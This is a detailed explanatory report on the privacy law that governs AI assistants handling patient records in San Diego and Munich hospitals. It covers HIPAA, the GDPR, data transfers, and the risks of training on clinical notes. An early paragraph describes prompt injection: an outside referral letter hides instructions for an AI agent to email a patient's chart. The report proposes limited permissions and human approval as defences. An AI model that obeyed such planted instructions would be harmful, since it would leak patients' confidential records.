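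Under OpenAI's guide, customers also may not use its services to maintain a designated record set, which is HIPAA's term for the records an organisation uses to make decisions about patients. Patients have a right to see these records. The finished discharge summary therefore belongs in the hospital's own system, not in a chat history at the vendor.

Agents need the closest attention because they can act on what they read. A referral letter from an outside clinic could contain hidden instructions for any AI system to email the patient's chart to a certain address. A model that only drafts summaries might produce a strange sentence, but an agent with access to email could send the chart. This attack is called prompt injection, and no filter stops it reliably. The hospital can limit the damage by giving the agent only the requesting clinician's permissions and requiring a person to approve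 anything that leaves the hospital.

Hospitals can easily neglect the availability of patient data when they focus on leaks. Under OpenAI's guide, the customer is responsible for backups and emergency access to PHI, so a hospital needs a plan for vendor outages and account suspensions.

### The Security Rule update of January 2025

HHS proposed a much more detailed Security Rule in January 2025. The present rule lets organisations skip some measures, including encryption, if they document why the measure is not reasonable for them and adopt an equivalent where they can. The proposal would make nearly all measures mandatory and would require encryption, multi-factor authentication, a regularly updated inventory of technology, and yearly written confirmation from business associates that they have the required technical safeguards. HHS also said in its commentary on the proposal that an organisation's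 risk analysis should consider what PHI an AI tool can access and who receives its output.

None of these proposed changes to the Security Rule is in force. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government now lists the update as a "long-term action". The July 2027 date is only a projection, and the previous projected date for a final rule was May 2026. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*.

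Some objections concern clarity. The proposal calls for encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow "current authoritative source recommendations", without naming the standards or sources. The EHR Association, the trade group for makers of health record software, lists this among its concerns in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026). Open wording lets a rule keep up with technology, but it leaves a hospital unsure whether an investigator will accept its choice.

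The company would be sensible to adopt the main measures anyway. Encryption, multi-factor authentication and an inventory of where PHI goes are good practice for a product that sends records over the internet, and hospital buyers are likely to ask about them. The present rule already requires the risk analysis, so both parties still have to examine their prompts and logs despite the delay.

### Chatbots that patients use on their own

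HIPAA usually doesn't protect a patient who types the same symptoms into a consumer chatbot, because the chatbot's maker is neither a covered entity nor working for one. This applies to OpenAI's ChatGPT Health even when a user connects it to hospital records. Anthropic added similar connections for paying Claude users in January 2026. The hospital must protect the record until it sends it, but is generally not responsible for what happens to the record once the patient's chosen app receives it.

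Amazon also launched a health assistant in January 2026, for patients of One Medical, the clinic chain it owns. One Medical is a health care provider, so HIPAA applies to what its patients tell the assistant, whatever technology the assistant uses.

The November 2026 Privacy Rule makes this boundary more explicit with a new definition of a personal health application as a consumer-directed app that covered entities and business associates do not manage (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). Patients can have their electronic records sent to such apps free of charge. Covered entities will have 15 days to answer a request for access, down from 30, with one possible extension of 30 days. The rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, and covered entities must comply within 180 days after that, with longer to amend some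 existing BAAs.

More records will probably leave HIPAA's protection as a result. The case for allowing this is strong for patients with complicated conditions. Kristen Valdes, whose company b.well connects health records to apps, told a conference in November that she uses more than 40 patient portals for her daughter, who has a rare disease. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients' access through personal health apps* (2026) reports that she welcomes the change. But a patient may see the same laboratory results in two apps and not realise that different laws protect the results in each.

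Outside HIPAA, the main federal protection comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. OpenAI said at launch that it would not use conversations in ChatGPT Health to train its foundation models, and the FTC could treat breaking that promise as deception. The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which applies to many health apps that HIPAA does not cover. The rule covers electronic records that a person manages or controls and that can draw information from several sources. A chatbot connected to hospital records and a fitness tracker appears to fit. A company can violate the rule by sharing data without the user's permission, even if no hacker is involved. In its first case under the rule, in 2023, the FTC accused the drug-discount company GoodRx of sharing users' health information with Facebook, Google and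 others for advertising, and GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million.

State laws add further requirements. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires consent to collect or share more consumer health data than the requested service needs, and it lets individuals sue. California's medical confidentiality statute treats some businesses that offer consumers software for managing their medical information as health care providers. The statute could cover a chatbot that stores a California patient's records, although it was written before such products existed.

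These rules depend heavily on what the company promised and what the user agreed to. They do not give the user the protection of the minimum necessary standard that applies to a hospital, or of a business associate agreement (BAA) restricting the vendor. A consumer product may still handle data carefully, but the user has to read its terms to find out.

### Functions A and C in San Diego

The table assumes that Function C follows UpDoc's design, with ordinary code calculating the dose.

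| Step | Function A: discharge summary | Function C: insulin advice |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A doctor signs in through the hospital | A patient signs in to the company's app |
| Data collected | Notes from this stay, allergies and current medication | The reported reading, recent doses and the clinician's plan |
| Sent to the vendor | The selected notes, without name or record number where possible | The patient's message and the context needed to answer it |
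| Kept by the vendor | Nothing, if the contract and endpoint allow | Nothing, on the same conditions |
| Returned | A draft for the doctor to edit and sign | The dose from the company's code, with the model's conversational text |
| Stored | The signed summary in the hospital's record | The reading and the advice in the hospital's record |

Both functions need the same two BAAs, one between the hospital and the company and one between the company and the vendor. HIPAA still covers Function C even though the patient is at home, because the company runs the app for the hospital. If the vendor is OpenAI, the company has to manage the patients' accounts itself, since customers may not create accounts for patients directly on OpenAI's services.

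Function C has risks that Function A does not. Someone else may pick up the patient's phone, so the app should require a sign-in and keep readings out of lock-screen notifications. CARE-link exchanges messages with patients over WhatsApp, but the San Diego company would do better to keep the conversation in its own app unless the messaging company will sign a BAA. If the patient later copies the advice into ChatGPT to ask whether the dose looks right, HIPAA does not protect that copy, though it still protects the hospital's.

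## Handling patient data in use under the GDPR

When a doctor in Munich asks the assistant for a treatment suggestion, the software handles the record as it does in San Diego. Under the GDPR, each step, from retrieving the notes to sending them to the vendor, counts as processing personal data and needs a legal basis. The regulation applies to hospitals, software companies and app makers alike, with no list of covered entities like HIPAA's. It exempts a patient who types in their own symptoms at home, but not the company that receives them.

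### Two legal grounds for one prompt

Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing health data unless one of ten exceptions applies. A hospital needs both one of these exceptions and one of the six general grounds in Article 6. The Court of Justice confirmed in December 2023, in a case about a German medical assessment service (C-667/21), that the exception for health care does not replace the Article 6 ground.

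The legal basis under Article 6 depends on who runs the hospital and what the assistant is doing. A private hospital can usually rely on its treatment contract with the patient, and a public hospital can usually rely on its public task if national law sets out that task. Function A, which drafts the discharge summary, also helps the hospital meet its legal duty under the German Civil Code to document treatment.

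The usual Article 9 exception covers processing that is necessary for diagnosis, treatment or the management of health services. It requires a basis in law or a contract with a health professional, and someone under a duty of professional secrecy must handle the data or be responsible for its handling. The hospital must therefore pass that duty on to the company and the vendor.

In *Huber*, a 2008 case about a German register of foreign residents, the Court accepted that processing can be necessary if it lets an authority apply the law more effectively. By analogy, a hospital can defend an assistant as necessary if it saves doctors time or catches their mistakes, even though doctors managed without one for decades. The hospital needs evidence that the assistant does so and that a less intrusive tool would not do as well.

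The exception for care also has limits. In January 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced fines of €55,000 each for three local health authorities in Friuli Venezia Giulia that had run an algorithm over patients' records to find people at risk of complications from Covid-19. The regulator found that they had no adequate legal ground, had not informed the patients and had not done an impact assessment. The algorithm was not a language model, but the Munich hospital would face the same objection if it used Function B to search all its past patients' records for likely complications.

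### Why consent is usually the wrong ground

Asking patients for consent often causes problems. Consent must be freely given, and a sick person who depends on the hospital may not feel able to refuse. Patients can also withdraw consent at any time, which for Function A could mean halfway through a hospital stay. The hospital would then have to produce the summary another way, without disadvantaging the patient. Asking is also misleading if the hospital intends to process the record on another legal ground whatever the patient answers.

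Consent suits optional uses of patient data, such as donating it to improve a product. Other laws may also require it. German criminal law forbids recording a private conversation without permission, so a hospital that records consultations with an ambient scribe needs the patient's agreement even if it relies on the GDPR's care exception for the note.

### Controller and processor

The controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. For the treatment suggestion, the hospital is the controller, the company is its processor and the vendor is a sub-processor. Article 28 requires a contract that limits the processor to documented instructions and provides for confidentiality, security, audits, and deletion or return of the data when the service ends. The company may use the vendor only with the hospital's authorisation.

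This contract resembles a business associate agreement but leaves the contractor less freedom. A processor that sets its own purpose for the data becomes the controller for that use and needs its own legal grounds under Articles 6 and 9.

| Use of the prompt | Controller | Likely Article 9 exception |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a treatment | Hospital | Health care |
| Investigating a faulty answer from a device | Company | Safety of medical devices |
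| Looking for misuse of the vendor's service | Disputed | Unclear if the vendor is the controller |
| Improving the vendor's general model | Vendor | Usually explicit consent |

The care exception does not cover a vendor's use of patient data to improve its model, because that use is not part of the patient's treatment. The hospital would also need a legal ground for giving the vendor data for this purpose. It should insist on a contract clause forbidding such use. Whether the trained model would itself contain personal data is a separate question about training.

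Misuse monitoring is harder to classify. A vendor looks like a controller if it alone decides which prompts to keep, for how long and who reads them, though it can argue that it is still a processor because keeping the service secure is part of what the hospital is paying for. Most of this dispute doesn't arise if the vendor retains no prompts.

The MDR requires the company to monitor how its device performs after sale, which gives it a legitimate purpose of its own for processing patient data. It can keep what it needs to investigate a wrong insulin instruction, for example, but this duty does not justify storing every conversation.

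### The impact assessment for Function B

Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, and it lists large-scale use of health data as an example. The Munich hospital must therefore complete one before the first doctor uses Function B. It must consult its data protection officer and, where appropriate, ask patients or their representatives for their views. The company has to help, because only it knows what data the software sends and where.

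The assessment starts with a description of the processing. For Function B, the description would follow one request from the doctor's screen to the retrieval store, the company's servers, the vendor's model, the filter and back to the screen. At each point the hospital notes which data are present, who can see them, which country they are in and when they are deleted.

The hospital then considers whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. It should ask whether doctors could get the same help from a guideline search that uses no patient data. They probably could for a simple case, but for a patient who has kidney disease and takes seven drugs, the software's suggestion is useful only if the software has data on both.

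The next part covers the risks to patients, and the last part sets out the measures against them. Neither covers the hospital's legal or financial risks. The ratings below are invented, and a real hospital would base them on its own tests.

| Risk to the patient | Likelihood | Severity | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval returns another patient's notes | Low | High | Restrict each search to the open record and test this before every release |
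| A doctor accepts a wrong suggestion under time pressure | Medium | High | Show the supporting passages, exclude emergencies and review a sample of cases |
| Suggestions are worse for some groups | Unknown | High | Compare results by age, sex and first language before launch |
| Vendor staff read the prompt | Low | Medium | Agree zero retention in writing and check each endpoint |
| An employee looks up a neighbour's illness | Medium | Medium | Apply the health record's access rights and log every request |
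| The assistant repeats a diagnosis that a doctor has corrected | Medium | Medium | Update the retrieval store whenever the record changes |

The hospital can't go live with "unknown" in the table. It must get the missing results or restrict the function to patients for whom it has them. If a high risk remains after all the measures, the hospital must consult the data protection authority before starting. The authority then has up to eight weeks to give written advice and can extend this by six. The hospital must also review the assessment when the risk changes, as it may when the vendor withdraws the model version.

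### Informing patients and limiting the prompt

The hospital has to tell patients what it does with their data even if it doesn't ask for their consent. The notice must cover the purposes and legal grounds, the recipients, any transfer outside the EU, how long the hospital keeps the data, and the patient's rights. A general reference to "modern IT systems" would not be enough. A better notice would explain that doctors use software that sends parts of the record to a language model, name the company that runs the model and the country where it runs, and add that a doctor decides on the treatment.

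A hospital needs to know the names of those who receive its patients' data, because patients can ask for them. In January 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service (C-154/21), the Court of Justice held that a person who asks who has received their data is normally entitled to the recipients' actual identities, not just categories such as "IT providers".

Article 5 requires the personal data in a prompt to be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. Unlike HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, it has no exception for treatment. If a doctor asks Function B about high blood pressure, the prompt probably needs current drugs, kidney function, allergies and recent readings. It probably doesn't need a psychiatric report from ten years ago, unless the patient still takes a drug from that time.

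The data must also be adequate, because a prompt without the kidney results could lead the model to suggest a dangerous dose. The company could send a fixed set of safety information with every request, add passages relevant to the question, and let the doctor widen the search. To choose that fixed set, it could remove one kind of data at a time and check whether the suggestions get worse.

Replacing the patient's name with a code reduces the harm from a leak, but the data remain personal for the hospital, which holds the key. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P) that such data might not count as personal for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The company should be cautious about relying on this for clinical notes, because a rare diagnosis, a date and a home town can be enough to identify someone.

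Patients can also object when a public hospital processes their data on the basis of its public task. The hospital may continue if it shows compelling grounds, but providing a setting that turns the assistant off for individual patients is easier.

### Automated decisions after the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The choice of a medical treatment can easily have such an effect. It has become harder to determine whether a human makes that choice.

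SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held (C-634/21) that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither firm would have owed her a real explanation, since SCHUFA would have decided nothing and the lender did not know how the score worked.

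Function B resembles the score in some ways. Doctors are free to reject its suggestions, but if they accept nearly all of them within seconds, a patient could argue that the software decides. The hospital could reasonably reply that doctors examine the patient, know things that are missing from the record and have a professional duty to judge for themselves, whereas a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. A high acceptance rate would not settle the matter, because the suggestions may simply be good. The hospital would learn more by planting errors in test cases and counting how many the doctors catch.

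Function C has no doctor between the software and the patient. The company can argue that the clinician made the decision by setting the treatment plan, or that the patient makes it by choosing to inject. But most patients will follow the app's instructions, and a wrong dose can put them in hospital. If Article 22 applies, paragraph 4 allows decisions based on health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

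It would therefore be prudent for the hospital to ask for explicit consent to automated dosing, even though it relies on the care exception for the rest of the processing. Consent is less of a problem here because a patient who refuses can still get doses from the clinic by telephone. The app also needs to give patients a quick way to reach a clinician who can change the dose.

Patients may ask how the software reached its result. In February 2025 the Court held in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If ordinary code sets the dose, as in UpDoc, the company can explain, for example, that the plan adds two units because the morning reading was above target on three days. Nobody could reliably give such an explanation if a language model had chosen the dose.

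### Sending the prompt to an American vendor

Under the GDPR, sending a prompt from Munich to a server in the United States is a transfer, and so is letting an engineer in California read a prompt stored in Frankfurt. Each transfer needs a legal basis in addition to the two grounds for processing the data.

#### The Data Privacy Framework

The simplest basis for sending patient data to an American vendor is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework of 2023, under which the European Commission treats data protection as adequate at American companies that certify they follow a set of privacy principles. More than 3,700 organisations took part in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The hospital should check that the vendor is on the public list of participants.

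The EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework is valid, but the Court of Justice annulled both of its predecessors over American surveillance, Safe Harbor in 2015 and the Privacy Shield in 2020, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, sued to annul the current framework. He disputes the independence of the American court that hears Europeans' surveillance complaints and objects to the bulk collection of data. The EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025, and his appeal is pending. In a discussion published by the Cross-Border Data Forum, Theodore Christakis predicted that the Court of Justice would find the appeal inadmissible because the framework affects Latombe no differently from millions of others. Such a ruling would leave his objections undecided.

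A newer problem is the independence of the FTC, which polices the companies' promises under the framework. EU law requires independent supervision of data protection, but on 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President may remove FTC commissioners without cause. The Austrian privacy group noyb, whose founder Max Schrems brought the two earlier cases, argued in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the framework had collapsed, since the Commission's decision relies on the FTC 259 times. The chair of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, was more restrained. Talus (2026), in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, asked the Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affects the framework.

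American and European officials told a conference in November that the president's power to remove FTC commissioners does not undermine the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, said that the FTC can still enforce companies' commitments, and that complaints go through the company, an independent dispute body and arbitration before they reach the agency. This explains why the FTC seldom has to act, but it doesn't answer the legal objection that the authority at the end of the process must be independent. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional lawyers, argues that the removal power alone rules out oversight comparable to the European standard. IAPP's *Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism*, an opinion piece, argues that the separate mechanism for surveillance complaints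 survives. Both could be right, since they concern different parts of the framework. According to Duball, noyb had not yet filed its new case by mid-November.

#### Standard clauses

The usual alternative is standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms that the Commission has approved in advance. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said at the same conference that *Slaughter* does not affect them, because they rely on other institutions for enforcement.

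But since the 2020 judgment, data exporters have had to check that the destination country's law does not defeat the clauses. The main concern is Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets officials compel American technology providers to help with surveillance. That power runs until March 2027, and Congress is weighing its renewal (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). If the Court annulled the framework over surveillance, the same reasoning would weaken the clauses. A judgment about the FTC alone would weaken them less.

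#### National rules and European hosting

German hospitals cannot rely on the clauses alone. Section 393 of Book V of the Social Code allows them and their contractors to process health data in the cloud only in Germany, elsewhere in the EU, in a few countries with equivalent status, or in a country with an adequacy decision. The cloud provider also needs an establishment in Germany and a security audit known as a C5 attestation. If the Court annulled the framework, the Munich hospital would no longer be allowed to use a model hosted in the United States, even if the company had signed the clauses.

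Doctors are also bound by professional secrecy, and in Germany a doctor who reveals a patient's secret without authority commits a crime under section 203 of the Criminal Code. Since 2017 doctors may share what is necessary with outside service providers, but they must make sure the provider's people commit to secrecy. The hospital should get this commitment from the company and have the company get it from the vendor. An ordinary confidentiality clause that doesn't mention section 203 may not be enough.

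In France, a company that hosts patient records for a hospital needs an HDS certificate, and since May 2026 all certified hosts have had to store the data in the European Economic Area. The rule would clearly cover a retrieval store that holds copies of patient notes, but a vendor that generates an answer without keeping any data could argue that it is not a host.

For the Munich hospital, the practical answer is a model that runs in the EU. The contract should cover both storage and computation, since a vendor may store data in Europe but run the model elsewhere. European hosting removes routine transfers of data out of the EU but not all the risk, because American law can apply to data that an American company controls abroad. The company making the product could go further and run a model with downloadable weights in a European data centre. It would have to maintain the model itself, but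 no vendor could withdraw the version the company had tested its product with.

### The proposals to amend the GDPR

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that includes changes to the GDPR. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, and Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). None of the package is law as of December 2026, so the hospital must apply the current text. The AI Act amendments that took effect in July came from a separate proposal.

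| Commission proposal | Effect on the Munich hospital | Response so far |
|---|---|---|
| Data are not personal for a holder that cannot identify the person | Coded prompts might fall outside the GDPR at the vendor | Member states keep the current definition |
| Legitimate interests can justify developing and operating AI | Small, since health data still need an Article 9 exception | Member states keep the idea |
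| New Article 9 exception for AI | Small, as explained below | Member states add safeguards |
| Automated decisions allowed in listed cases | None on the limit for health data | An early Council draft appeared to drop it |
| Refusal of access requests made for other purposes | Could affect patients who plan to sue | Data protection authorities object |
| One EU list and template for impact assessments | Less paperwork for a group with hospitals in several countries | Data protection authorities approve |

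The proposed change to the definition of personal data mattered most to device makers. Sidley's *EU Digital Omnibus* told them in late 2025 to expect more certainty about coded data. EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* reports that the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor objected in February that the change went beyond the Court's case law. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, member state governments kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymisation.

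The proposed Article 9 exception does not fit a clinical assistant. The text reproduced in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025) would require developers to avoid collecting health data and to remove any they find, or protect it if removal takes disproportionate effort. That helps with a general chatbot whose training data happens to include details of someone's illness. Function B needs the patient's diagnosis in every prompt, so the hospital would still rely on the exception for care.

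The proposal on access requests could matter more to patients. In October 2023 the EU Court of Justice held (C-307/22) that a man who wanted his dental records to pursue a claim against his dentist did not have to give a reason, and that the first copy was free. Under the Commission's text, a hospital could refuse a request or charge for it if the patient abused the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The Commission wants to relieve organisations of tactical requests from people preparing lawsuits. The data protection authorities accept the concern about abuse but don't think a request's purpose should determine whether it is abusive. German patients would keep a separate right under the Civil Code to see their records.

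### HIPAA and the GDPR compared

| | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Providers, insurers, clearinghouses and their contractors | Almost anyone who processes personal data |
| Legal ground for care | Treatment needs no authorisation | One ground under Article 6 and one exception under Article 9 |
| Limit on data | Minimum necessary, with an exception for treatment | Data minimisation, with no such exception |
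| Access to records | 30 days, falling to 15 under the new rule | One month, which the hospital can extend by two |
| Objection and human review | No general right | Rights under Articles 21 and 22, in some cases |
| Compensation | Patients cannot sue under HIPAA itself | Patients can claim damages |
| Transfers abroad | No ban, but part of the risk analysis | Adequacy decision, standard clauses or another listed basis |

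The difference in scope between the GDPR and HIPAA is clearest outside the hospital. If a patient in Munich copies the insulin advice into a consumer chatbot, the GDPR still covers the copy, whereas HIPAA would not, because the chatbot's maker becomes a controller of health data under the GDPR and needs its own legal grounds for processing it.

The two hospitals cannot pool records freely just because they belong to one group. If a specialist in San Diego opens a Munich patient's chart through the assistant, the group is transferring data to the United States, even if the model runs in Frankfurt. A non-profit hospital generally cannot join the Data Privacy Framework, because the FTC has no authority over most non-profits. The group would need standard contractual clauses between its hospitals, or a setting that keeps each hospital's records out of the other's searches.

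## Training or fine-tuning a model on patient records

The company would like to train Function A on years of discharge summaries from the two hospitals, so that it writes the way their doctors do. In the steps described so far, the assistant only handles a record while it answers a request. Training on records needs its own legal grounds, and parts of a record may stay in the model.

### Retrieval, evaluation and fine-tuning

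Retrieval does not change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. If the hospital deletes a note from the retrieval store, the model cannot use it in later answers.

Evaluating a model on patient records doesn't change its parameters. A company runs the model on old cases, and doctors score the drafts. This leaves a test set, outputs and score sheets, all of which the company can find and delete. But developers sometimes paste a good example from the test set into the system prompt, and then that patient's summary goes to the vendor with every request.

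Fine-tuning goes through the training notes, usually several times, and adjusts the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to produce the words that come next. Every patient's notes affect the same parameters, so nobody can find the ones that hold a particular record and delete them. A review, *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, reports that models memorise rare sequences at much higher rates than common text. Repetition also increases memorisation, and doctors often copy old notes into new ones.

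### What trained models reproduce

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic test so far. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 American family-practice patients, all with at least one sensitive diagnosis. They then prompted it to write a note about a particular patient and compared the result with that patient's real notes.

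An attacker who knew only the patient's age, sex, marital status, occupation and number of children learned almost nothing. On average, 4.8% of the generated note matched the real ones, and the model revealed diagnoses no better than chance. The model leaked much more when the attacker had the details on an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and practice location), and 95.9% of the generated notes then contained at least one passage copied word for word from the patient's records.

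The output also revealed diagnoses. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. When it attributed either to a patient, it was right at least 98% of the time, in a test group where about half the patients had the condition. To check whether the model was just guessing from age and sex, the researchers ran the same prompts for similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. The average score across six diagnoses was 0.22 lower for these patients.

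Some of the copying was harmless. About 36% of the copied text was template wording, and 45% of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes. The test was also close to a worst case, because Ronaghi and colleagues left the identifiers in and did not go on to train the model as a chat assistant.

Fine-tuning for a narrower task carries the same risk. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale to diagnose patients. It named the right diagnosis first in 54.8% of cases, up from 48.6%. But when they gave it the openings of its training records, it reproduced 3,192 identifiers, including 901 names. This attack requires already having part of the record, which is a strong assumption. The model copied a long passage in 2.3% of cases when given the first 50 tokens (words or parts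 of words) and in 28.2% when given the first 500.

Other attacks only try to find out whether a person's data were in the training set. That alone can be harmful, for example if everyone in the set had cancer. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek and Yun, 2025) found limited but measurable leakage of this kind from a clinical question-answering model. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, a 2026 study of diagnostic models in *Nature*, found near-perfect attack success for some patients even where the overall result looked like guessing. The risk was higher for patients from underrepresented groups and for those whose data had trained larger models. The attacker needs access to the model, a copy of the person's data and the means to train similar models, according to *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from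 AI models* (2026), a summary from TUM, the lead researchers' university. Few people have all three, but a criminal with stolen hospital files might.

### De-identification under HIPAA

HIPAA does not restrict the use of de-identified data, so a hospital can train a model on de-identified notes, or sell them, without asking patients. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) describes the two de-identification methods that HIPAA allows.

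Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, contact details, record numbers, dates more exact than the year, and most geographic detail below the state level. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under expert determination, a qualified person certifies and documents that the risk of re-identification is very small. *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018) notes that Safe Harbor reduces legal risk because the law spells it out, but removes details that researchers may need. For example, a discharge summary without dates no longer shows how quickly a patient recovered.

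#### Free-text notes

Removing names from a clinical note is harder than removing 18 columns from a spreadsheet, because a name can appear anywhere in the note, in any spelling. Tools that work well at one hospital may fail at another. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. Language models may do better on unusual identifiers, but *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) warns that they can change clinical facts while removing names.

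Li and colleagues reviewed 200 of their model's outputs by hand and found 30 identifiers that their detection tool had missed. Of these, 23 were the patient's sex, which is not on HIPAA's Safe Harbor list, so the total overstates the problem under HIPAA. They also found 98 other sensitive details, such as substance use and family relationships, that a tool built around that list would not look for.

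Even perfect removal of identifiers leaves some risk. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a standard de-identification tool over 222,949 notes from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They trained a small language model to predict six facts from the remaining text, including sex, borough and the month of the note, and used the predictions to search a list of the hospital's patients. Their best attack had a 0.34% chance of picking the right person, about 37 times the best result from always guessing the most common values.

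Jiang and colleagues assumed that the attacker had a complete list of patients, which an outsider would rarely have. They extrapolated their rate to more than 800,000 people in American cities, but the extrapolation is doubtful because a longer list of candidates makes each guess less likely to be right. However, an attacker who also searched social media could do better than their model.

This result does not undermine Safe Harbor as a legal test. Under HHS's 2012 guidance, knowing about studies of re-identification methods does not by itself give a hospital "actual knowledge" about its own data. Expert determination is more demanding here, because the expert must consider what the expected recipient could do with other available information. In 2026, a determination that ignored language models would be hard to defend. HIPAA requires the risk of re-identification to be "very small" but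 sets no figure, so the expert has to decide whether 0.34% qualifies and justify that decision.

HIPAA has no specific test for whether a trained model contains protected health information (PHI). If a hospital properly de-identified its clinical notes before training, it can treat the model as outside HIPAA. If it trained the model on identifiable notes, the cautious assumption is that the model contains PHI and that giving it to another hospital is a disclosure. The results from Ronaghi and colleagues support that caution.

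#### De-identification by the company or the vendor

De-identifying a record is a use of PHI, so a contractor can do it for its own purposes only if its business associate agreement permits this. Once the contractor has lawfully de-identified the data, HIPAA no longer limits what it does with them, so the agreement can determine whether a hospital's notes are used to train a commercial model. The hospital can refuse permission, or it can specify the permitted purposes and the de-identification method. California also requires contracts for the sale or license of de-identified patient data to prohibit re-identification, which would affect the San Diego hospital.

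#### Research

HIPAA offers three main routes for researchers who need more than de-identified data:

- The patient signs an authorisation for the study.
- An institutional review board or privacy board waives authorisation, if the privacy risk is minimal and the research would be impracticable without the waiver and the data. Stanford's board approved a waiver of consent for Ronaghi and colleagues.
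- The hospital releases a limited data set, which leaves out names, contact details and record numbers but can keep dates, towns and postcodes. The recipient signs a data use agreement, and the data remain PHI.

The limited data set suits discharge summaries because it keeps the dates, though someone still has to find and remove the names in the text. HIPAA defines research as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, so a company that only wants to improve its own product may not qualify as doing research, even if a university is involved.

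### Grounds for reuse in the European Union

The GDPR has no list of identifiers that can be removed to take data outside the law, so pseudonymised notes, with codes in place of names, are normally still personal data. Training on them needs an Article 9 exception other than the one for care, which does not cover building a product. Explicit consent works if the hospital can get it. The exception for scientific research needs a basis in EU or national law.

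Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024 provides such a basis by letting hospitals reuse their own treatment data for quality assurance, research and statistics without patients' consent. Hospitals must pseudonymise the data and generally may not pass them to third parties. Under the GDPR a processor is not a third party, so the company could fine-tune a model on the Munich hospital's behalf. Tuning Function A to write better summaries for that hospital is arguably quality assurance. The company could not rely on the same ground to offer the tuned model to its other customers.

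#### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will open another route to patient records for training. From 26 March 2029, hospitals will have to make data from electronic health records available for reuse through national health data access bodies. Genetic data and several other categories will follow on 26 March 2031.

A company will apply for a permit for one of the listed purposes, which include training and testing algorithms for medical devices and AI systems. The regulation bans other purposes, such as decisions about a person's insurance. The company will work in a secure environment with anonymised data, or with pseudonymised data if its purpose requires them. It can take out only non-personal data, so it would probably have to show that a model trained there is anonymous before removing it. Patients can opt out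 without giving a reason, but opting out does not affect permits already granted.

### When a model is anonymous

Authorities have disagreed about whether a trained model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, because it holds only statistical relationships between fragments of words. In Opinion 28/2024, published that December, the EDPB (2024) rejected any such general rule and told authorities to decide case by case.

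Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood of extracting their personal data directly from the model and an insignificant likelihood of obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident. The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so a model that only hospital employees can reach may need less testing than one that anyone can download.

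A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to prove it. The EDPB expects data protection authorities to look at how the developer selected and cleaned the data, and whether it used methods such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model. Authorities should also look at the results of tests against known attacks, although passing shows resistance only to the attacks tested. If the documents do not support the claim, the developer may also have breached the GDPR's accountability rule.

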